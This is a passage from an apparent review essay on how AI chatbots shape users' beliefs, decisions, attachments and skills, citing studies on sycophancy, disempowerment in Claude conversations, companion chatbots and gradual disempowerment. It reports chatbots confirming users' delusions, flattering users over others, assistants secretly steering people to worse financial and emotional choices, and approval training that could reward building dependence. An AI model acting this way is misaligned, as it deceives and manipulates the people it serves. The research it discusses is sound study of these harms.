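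Warnings helped in political conversations, but Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling people about the bias in writing suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than arguments that someone else had written out in full. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased views themselves, since putting a view into words can change what the writer thinks. In a conversation, users can more easily recognise that a view comes from the chatbot and argue against it.

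In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Philosophers who think people are autonomous when they endorse what moves them would find little to object to, since the writers endorsed every sentence. On an account that requires people to respond to a wide range of reasons, the writers were less autonomous, because the assistant narrowed the range before they began to judge.

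These experiments support the influence side better than the chatbot debates do. Half a sentence in favour of the death penalty may contain no false statement, and a reader's disagreement with it is not grounds for calling it harmful. The problem lies in the pattern of suggestions and in the writers' failure to notice it. A defender of the content view can reply that the pattern is still a fact about outputs, since an auditor could count how many suggestions favour each side without asking users what they believe. But the reason to care about the pattern would be its effect on users.

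Writing assistants can also change what readers believe about the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, then showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers who didn't know which were which. AI assistance made the writers seem more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the assisted text, even after learning about them. The assistant arguably did not override their judgement, since they knew what it did and chose its text anyway. But the readers did not choose to have their impressions distorted, and in a further test with 8,798 people, AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted more.

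### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI systems can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot greatly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another. They found that the reduction was still there two months later.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against the theory, and they rated their confidence again. In one study, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the other, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. Of those who had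 leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something else.

The original effects may have been unusually large. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which is still large for beliefs that are so hard to change.

Costello and colleagues also removed features of the conversation one at a time to see which were necessary. Participants' confidence in their theory fell about as much when they were told that the AI would try to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, or when the replies were roughly half as long. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences larger than half the effect, so any of these features might matter somewhat. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence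 fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. In the second study, a single message tailored to the person's theory achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

There is a good case that these conversations support autonomy. The chatbot answered the reasons people had given for their beliefs, and those who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Deference to a machine can't be the main explanation, because in a separate experiment, beliefs weakened by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In data from the 2024 study, people who scored higher on a measure of open-mindedness changed their beliefs more, but they answered those questions after the conversation, so being persuaded might have made some of them describe themselves as more open-minded. Most participants in the new studies still leaned towards believing their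 theory afterwards, as one would expect if they were weighing the evidence rather than simply accepting what the chatbot said.

Sceptics reply that the same technique can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI did this. If a chatbot can argue someone into a theory as well as out of it, whether that person ends up with a true belief depends on whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions. On this view, the experiments that reduced conspiracy beliefs influenced people for the better, but the improvement was largely not the participants' own doing.

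This sets too high a standard. A good history teacher helps her pupils think for themselves when she teaches them a true account of the French Revolution, even though she could probably convince them of a false one. They can use what they learn later, perhaps to catch somebody else's mistake. Christman requires an autonomous person to have minimally accurate information, and a believer who learns why a theory is false is closer to meeting that condition, even if the chatbot could also have persuaded him of something false.

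The experiments tested whether people respond to good evidence, and many do. They didn't test whether the same people would have resisted bad evidence presented just as fluently, and the near-zero correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests that many would not. Someone who gives up a false theory after such a conversation has reached a better belief by considering reasons, but may be no harder to mislead the next time.

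## Effects on what people value, choose and can do for themselves

A person can know all the relevant facts and still make a choice that doesn't fit their values, or let a chatbot make it for them. This is harder to measure than a change of opinion because researchers have no scale for how far a decision, such as staying with a partner, was the person's own. They have instead looked for warning signs in real conversations and run experiments on advice, money and companionship.

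### Warning signs in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so they could use data that outsiders rarely get.

They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, though she really values nature more. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she then sends because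 she is short of time.

A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it does. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what the patient knows about her illness. This creates a potential for harm even if the doctor is scrupulous.

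A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model then rated each of these as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as strong attachment to the chatbot or a personal crisis.

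| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

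The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with only moderate potential for it, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. The signs included users who acted on a false belief the chatbot had endorsed, and users who regretted sending a message it had drafted, some of whom wrote "It wasn't me."

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

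Most of these users had asked for the kind of reply they got. They wanted to know whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or what to say next. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages to send word for word, and the chatbot also told them how many hours to wait before replying. The chatbot rarely made up facts. When it risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with what the user already suspected, often about another person's thoughts. Many of these replies would be hard to fact-check, since nobody in the conversation knows what the other person thinks.

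### How far to trust the ratings

To check the larger model's ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

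The severe ratings are also so rare that even a low error rate could distort the total, as happened with Amazon's filter for abuse images. About 1,140 conversations were rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations that passed screening, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Some serious cases were likely missed too, because in a separate test the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

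The most serious limitation is that, for privacy reasons, the researchers could only study each conversation separately. The rating guide gives "should I send this now?" as an example of mild potential, so if the woman in case D opened a new chat each evening, her conversations might never be rated moderate. The study also misses people who follow bad advice and either never return to complain or never realise that anything went wrong. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

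They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice in ways that didn't fit their values, since many of them had noticed and regretted it.

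This suggests, but doesn't establish, that training on user approval makes chatbots more disempowering, because each vote covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that scores replies during training. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 replies and picked the one with the highest score. Despite users' apparent preference for disempowering replies, this selection didn't make them much more common, but it didn't make them much less common either.

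### Confirmed delusions

In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' stories became more elaborate over dozens of exchanges. Other users said they were prophets or gods, and the chatbot encouraged them in the same way. Some users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs ended relationships, moved away or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most gave no sign of doubt afterwards.

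Newspapers and medical journals have described similar cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. These reports can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but rarely that it caused one. Someone who is becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot because it is always available, and might have become just as ill without it. The chatbot could still make the illness worse if it replaced a friend who would have expressed doubt. Case reports can't measure the size of this effect, and reporters don't hear about people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

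The sycophantic version of GPT‑4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is sometimes cited alongside these cases, but OpenAI's explanations don't show how it affected people in the few days they used it. To measure such effects, researchers have to randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in how much they agree with users.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

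Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how people are affected when a chatbot endorses their behaviour. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to endorse what the participant had done or to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

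In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no significant difference to either measure, and neither did whether participants thought a human had written it. Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

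It is less clear that the endorsing chatbot harmed anyone. In the imagined quarrels, the strangers' verdict is some evidence that participants became more confident of something false. But nobody knew who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them.

The comparison was also between an approving and a disapproving chatbot, with no neutral one. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Still, part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people unusually contrite. Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that in one experiment it was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people get advice like that in ordinary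 life.

Tappin argues that the right comparison is with what would have happened to the same people without the AI system, known as the counterfactual baseline. Without a chatbot, someone who has quarrelled with her sister would probably talk to her husband or a friend, who might take her side even more readily than the chatbot would. If so, even a sycophantic chatbot could be an improvement.

One good reply is that people know their friends are biased in their favour and can allow for it. Participants in the experiments often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger among those who thought their adviser was objective. The endorsing replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view. As in case C, a user who thinks she has heard a fair account has less reason to look for what is missing. But none of the experiments included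 a friend, so they don't show whether people discount a friend's support enough to make it safer than a chatbot's.

A single conversation about a quarrel may not matter much if the person soon hears other views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one of them, after three weeks, people using a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

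These results make the three-week habit more worrying than the single conversation, because participants now find less satisfaction in the company of the people who might correct a one-sided account. The results don't show that participants' relationships got worse, since that would require asking their friends and relatives too.

Personalisation seems to have less effect than repeated use on how people see a chatbot. Google DeepMind researchers asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest had one with no personal information. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, mainly to repeated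 use. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also steer its users towards something its operator wants. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to make decisions about money, such as what to buy, and about emotional matters, such as how to resolve a conflict. Each participant talked to one of three assistants. The first only tried to help, the second secretly tried to steer people towards an option that was worse for them, and the third had the same secret aim but was also given established psychological tactics.

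Both manipulative assistants made people much more likely to rate the hidden option above the best one. For financial decisions, the odds were 5.2 times as high with the plain manipulative assistant as with the helpful one, and 8.0 times as high with the one that had tactics. For emotional decisions, they were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high. The share of people who preferred the worse option rose by a smaller factor than the odds did. If 20% of people with the helpful assistant preferred it, odds 5.2 times as high would raise that to about 57%, just under three times as many.

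The researchers found no clear evidence that the psychological tactics helped overall. The hidden aim was enough to steer people's decisions, so an operator would not need expertise in manipulation. However, the study was small and the decisions were hypothetical, and people may be easier to steer when they have nothing at stake.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, partly answer that objection by using real money. Participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was cheaper whatever amount they invested, but not obviously so. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), participants earned more if they chose well. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants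 knew it belonged to a bank with an interest in the outcome. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

This is strong evidence that people will follow a chatbot against their own interests, and that disclosing a conflict of interest may not protect them. It is weaker evidence about effects on people's values, because participants wanted to earn money throughout and the chatbot only misled them about how to do it. An auditor could identify the bad advice by comparing the two funds' costs, without knowing what participants valued.

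The emotional decisions are closer to the woman's situation in case C. In those decisions, the researchers had to decide for themselves which option was best for the participant. That may be reasonable in a laboratory scenario, but an outsider who made that judgement about a real woman and her partner would be doing what critics accuse the chatbot of doing.

### Weeks and months with a companion

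Dependence on a chatbot is easier to defend if it makes people happier or less lonely, and several trials have tested whether it does. The largest is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

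After the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were keener to have AI companionship in future. Both effects were strongest for moderately warm versions. In the researchers' comparison of 100 models, the typical 2025 release was slightly cooler than that.

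Warmth made no detectable difference to mental health. The estimated effect on depression, anxiety and general well-being combined was zero, and an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also close to zero. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, whichever version they used.

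Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and random variation in the ratings would put some people in every group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The effect is modest, and wanting something more while enjoying it less is much milder than being unable to cope without it.

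The trial compared kinds of chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether having a companion is better than having none. Studies with other comparisons have had conflicting results. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that in a two-week trial with 296 new university students, a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

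The results may differ because a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but doesn't give the user someone to spend time with in person, or because the two studies used different models and measures. In either case, a chatbot can relieve loneliness better than YouTube does and still be a poor substitute for another student.

Some claims that AI companions are addictive also look premature. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Daily use alone is therefore weak evidence of dependence, but the trial doesn't show that companions are harmless, since people can depend on a companion for things they would never expect from a word game.

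Most participants in these trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. People who choose a companion chatbot and keep using it for a year may be affected differently. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at first were more likely to be using it for companionship and confiding in it a year later. People with heavier use at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

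Chatbot use may have reduced the time people spent with others, but the study can't show which came first, because the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use. A man whose friends have moved away might first see fewer people, then feel worse, and then talk to a chatbot more. The associations were also small. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others. In addition, 63% of the original participants never took the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Zhang and colleagues corrected for measurable differences between those who took the second survey and those who didn't, but could not correct for other differences.

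Their survey and the month-long trial have complementary weaknesses. The trial assigned people at random, so it can show what caused the attachment, but a month of short conversations may be too little to affect anyone's social life. The survey covers people who have used companions for a long time, but it can't show the direction of causation.

### Skills people stop practising

People can also lose the ability to do something because an AI system usually does it for them. The clearest example in the report by Bengio and colleagues comes from four Polish clinics, where doctors had begun using an AI system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system, and in 22.4% after several months of often using it.

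If the system caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 went without a finding that the same doctors would previously have made. But the researchers did not assign the doctors or patients at random. The patients in the later period may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. It is plausible that the doctors had stopped searching as carefully, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

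Sharma and colleagues would count such a loss of skill as disempowerment only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. The doctors' loss matters mainly because of its effect on patients, whereas the woman in case D is losing practice in working out what she wants.

People can also fail to use a skill they still have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

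The evidence is stronger for the effect of extra work than for the effect of attitudes, because the researchers assigned extra work at random. They could not assign attitudes, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. The effect of extra work also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing anyone's mind about AI, which is to make suggestions as easy to reject as to accept.

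That remedy would do little for the woman in case D, who can already ignore the chatbot's advice without effort. To learn whether months of advice had weakened her judgement, researchers would have to do what the Polish clinics did by accident and observe how people like her decide without the chatbot. None of the companion trials did this. They asked participants how attached they felt and how often they followed the advice, but someone could score highly on both and still decide well alone.

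## The argument that influence on people is the main harm

Few of the experiments on beliefs, choices and skills found effects that were both large and lasting, and none of them followed users for years. People who think that influence is nevertheless the main harm done by AI systems mostly rely on an argument about how small effects add up. It has five premises:

1. Replies that are each acceptable can together damage a person's judgement.
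2. Small effects of this kind reach very many people and push them in the same direction.
3. Damaged judgement weakens people's ability to notice and correct every other harm.
4. Influence can wrong people even when it leaves them better off.
5. Checks on single outputs cannot detect any of this.

Unlike the case for putting content first, this argument relies on harms that people mostly can't see or count, so a critic can fairly ask for more than a plausible story at each step.

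### How acceptable replies can add up

In case D, a woman gets sensible advice every evening until she can't make personal decisions without it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives a similar, hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider others.

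Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how such a pattern could develop. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. Each message builds reliance at a rate η, and reliance fades at a rate δ:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The last factor means that reliance grows more slowly as the person has less independence left to lose. With invented values of 0.02 for η and 0.01 for δ, the woman follows the chatbot in 2% of her choices after the first evening and 63% after the hundredth, and her reliance eventually levels off at two-thirds. A message can raise ε even if it recommends what she would have done anyway. A reviewer who measured how far each message changed her behaviour could therefore find no change on any evening, even as her reliance grew.

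The model also shows why training on approval might encourage such messages. In Oberman's worked example, a message that builds dependence earns 0.1 less approval than the most helpful answer, but it raises the approval of each later answer by about 0.01, because people who rely on a chatbot question it less. Approval counts for 5% less with each exchange of delay, so the later gains outweigh the early loss only if at least 15 more exchanges follow. The best strategy for earning approval is therefore to begin by building dependence in sessions of 16 or more exchanges, and to give the most helpful answer every time in shorter ones.

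Oberman assumes that reliance grows with use and works out what follows. In the model, people either obey a message or do what they would have done without it. The model leaves out, for example, a driver who hears a recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Someone who uses advice this way may be thinking better than before. The model therefore supports the first premise only as a claim about what can happen.

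Critics reply that the effects researchers have measured are mostly small or short-lived. Little of the opinion change from one political conversation remained after five to ten months, and eight weeks of a chatbot's hidden arguments for or against basic income barely changed opinions. The second result is a particular problem for the argument because the experiment tested fairly directly whether influence accumulates. A defender can say that the chatbot seldom raised the subject, whereas the woman in case D asks for advice daily. That distinction is fair, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that ordinary use is enough to change people's politics.

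A better reply is that a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few users. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report by the European think tank CFG, argues that studies of social media find small average effects because they combine very different people and kinds of use. The same could be true of chatbots. If 2% of users lost one standard deviation of well-being and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. The month-long trial of companion chatbots could only show that average effects above about 0.05 standard deviations were unlikely, so it would probably have missed this harm.

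However, researchers would also see a tiny average effect if chatbots harmed nobody. Searching the data for a harmed minority can produce false alarms, and comparing heavy users with light users can also mislead. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) shows that people who receive more of something over a conversation, such as flattery, may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. A user in a crisis might receive more reassurance and also feel worse a month later for reasons unrelated to the reassurance. The first premise is plausible and has some support from case reports, but nobody knows how often such damage happens.

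### Small effects on very many people

An invented calculation shows why the second premise matters. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, and that each year a tenth of them ask it about a finely balanced personal decision. The chatbot has a slight lean towards caution, which makes each of them one percentage point more likely to choose the safer option:

500 million × 10% × 1% = 500,000 changed decisions a year

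Hardly any of these people could tell that the chatbot had made the difference. Researchers would need a trial with nearly 80,000 participants to detect the lean reliably.

Now suppose the same 50 million people ask their friends instead, and half of the friends lean one point towards caution and half lean one point towards boldness. The friends also change 500,000 decisions, about 250,000 in each direction, so the overall share of people who choose caution stays about the same. A shared direction therefore matters for an election, a birth rate or a culture, but it matters less for the number of individuals who make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made.

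A slant from training or hidden instructions pushes people in the same direction, because millions of them use the same model. Sycophancy instead encourages what each person already wants. If one woman wants to leave her partner and another wants to stay, a sycophantic chatbot supports both and makes each more certain of her choice.

The available figures on scale measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rate they found for Claude, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

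The main objection to the second premise is that friends, newspapers and search engines influence people too. In Tappin's view, only the difference from the counterfactual baseline (life without the chatbot) counts. Medical researchers compare a new drug with the existing treatment for the same reason. Tappin gives the example of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting may itself worsen symptoms. Compared with a human therapist, the same chatbot might have looked useless or even harmful.

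In the invented calculation, a chatbot with a one-point lean would be an improvement if it replaced friends who all leaned the same way by three points. The total of 500,000 is therefore a count of effects. To count harms, we would need to know what the chatbot replaced and which decisions turned out badly.

This objection is correct about totals, but the baseline is harder to identify than it looks. As Tappin points out, once everyone uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to one. A trial that takes chatbots away from a few hundred people would compare having a chatbot with not having one while everyone else still does. It could show that chatbots help their users even if everyone would have been better off if chatbots had never existed.

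The baseline also doesn't determine who wronged whom. A chatbot that deceives a woman about custody law still wrongs her, even if her brother-in-law would have told her the same lie.

Mass influence through words is also much older than AI. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, apparently because the men identified with its hero, who kills himself. But Goethe could not watch each reader's reactions or rewrite the ending for someone in danger. A chatbot's text responds to the user, and the company can monitor how people use it and change it after release. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies can be morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even though they can't fully control what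 their chatbots produce. This is a good reason to expect more of companies than of novelists, but it doesn't show that chatbots do more harm than novels.

### Judgement as a safeguard

Damage to people's judgement is unusual because it also weakens their ability to notice and correct harm. If a factory pollutes a river, the people who live nearby can test the water, complain and vote for a stricter council, but only if they can tell that something is wrong. In case B, where a chatbot invents a custody rule, the woman could have learned the truth from a lawyer. The same invented rule would be more dangerous if she had lost the habit of checking what the chatbot told her.

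Some evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. CFG describes research on programmers learning a new language. Those who had AI write or fix their code struggled to identify errors and understood the language less well than those who asked it to explain concepts. The difference suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it, though the groups' earlier abilities may also have differed.

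The third premise is too broad because it covers "every other harm". The classmate in case A doesn't need unusually good judgement to recognise a forged nude, and a nerve agent kills people whether or not they can think for themselves. Good judgement might help a society prevent such attacks, but so would securing laboratories. Other people can also notice a harm that its victim misses. For example, the woman's sister can correct the mistake if she knows the custody law.

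A more serious objection is that chatbots also inform people and widen their options. Tappin describes two experiments in which people answered questions about US crime rates and vaccine safety. Those who had explored the topics with ChatGPT gave more accurate answers than those who had done no research, and did about as well as those who had searched the internet. A later study in the UK found the same pattern with more topics and better chatbots. Results were mixed when chatbots were compared with material written by scientific experts.

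Chatbots may therefore improve people's ability to notice and correct harms, especially if they would otherwise have looked nothing up. For example, a woman who can't afford a lawyer could learn from a chatbot that she has a right to emergency housing. This would increase her autonomy as well as her knowledge, because she could then choose something she couldn't before.

A defender can reply that someone may know more facts and still be worse at noticing when the source of those facts is wrong. The experiments on crime and vaccines didn't test this possibility. So the third premise is best understood as a conditional claim. If AI use damages people's judgement overall, many other harms will be harder to correct, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether it does.

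### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. As AI replaces human work and thought, both of these sources of influence weaken.
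3. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Problems in one system make the others worse. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws.
5. People could therefore lose their influence over society permanently, even though no AI system ever seized power.

A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If machines produce the wealth and fight the wars, that reason disappears, even if elections continue. Culture could change in a similar way as AI systems write more of what people read and become companions to more people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that societies have not developed defences against harmful ideas from AI systems. These changes could happen even while each system does what its operator asked.

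Much of this argument is not about influence on people's minds. A worker whose strike no longer costs anybody anything may understand the situation perfectly and still be powerless. The scenario supports the third premise mainly through culture, where a change in what people want could stop them from objecting to changes elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that before AI systems replace people, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams act on values that aren't really theirs, important work will reflect those values.

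Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI system can deplete human agency even if it is faithful to our intentions. By agency they mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. A faithful system recommends whatever it expects a person to approve of. It can earn approval either by solving the person's problem or by leading the person to want something simpler. The second way is often easier, and an approval score doesn't show which one the system used. This can happen even if the system has no hidden goal of its own.

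Their simulations include an artificial agent that repeatedly chooses among four options with the same long-run value. When the agent's preferences drifted at random, it kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it expected the agent to value most, and slightly raised the value of that option. The increase was a 200th of the size of the random changes, yet over 10,000 choices, the agent came to choose mostly one option. A fixed limit on how far the system could change the agent's values preserved more of the options.

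The result depends on a feedback loop in the simulation's design. Recommending an option makes it more attractive, which makes the system more likely to recommend it again, and nothing in the simulation counteracts this. Real people's preferences also change for other reasons, such as boredom, arguments with family and new hobbies. The simulation is still useful because it shows that checking whether each recommendation fits the agent's current preferences would miss the problem. Each recommendation would pass, even though earlier recommendations helped to form those preferences.

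Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a scenario that includes feedback that makes the danger grow but leaves out the feedback that would slow it down. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies in conflicting ways and organised against them, so it would be unusual for a society to lose its influence without serious opposition.

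A defender might answer that damaged judgement would keep people from protesting. But if a lack of protest counts as evidence of damage, and protest shows only that the damage is incomplete, no observation could count against the theory. It would be better to choose a test in advance, such as whether people who object to an AI system can still get an institution to stop using it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Case D repeated a hundred million times would not meet this condition if people could still switch off their chatbots and relearn how to make decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems, just as a passenger controls where a taxi goes without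 steering, as long as the driver still takes instructions.

### Better off and still wronged

The fourth premise concerns process harm, like the harm to the smoker whom a chatbot frightened with invented statistics, so it doesn't depend on how large the effects are. A charity that secretly used a chatbot to keep couples together would arguably wrong even the women whose marriages turned out well.

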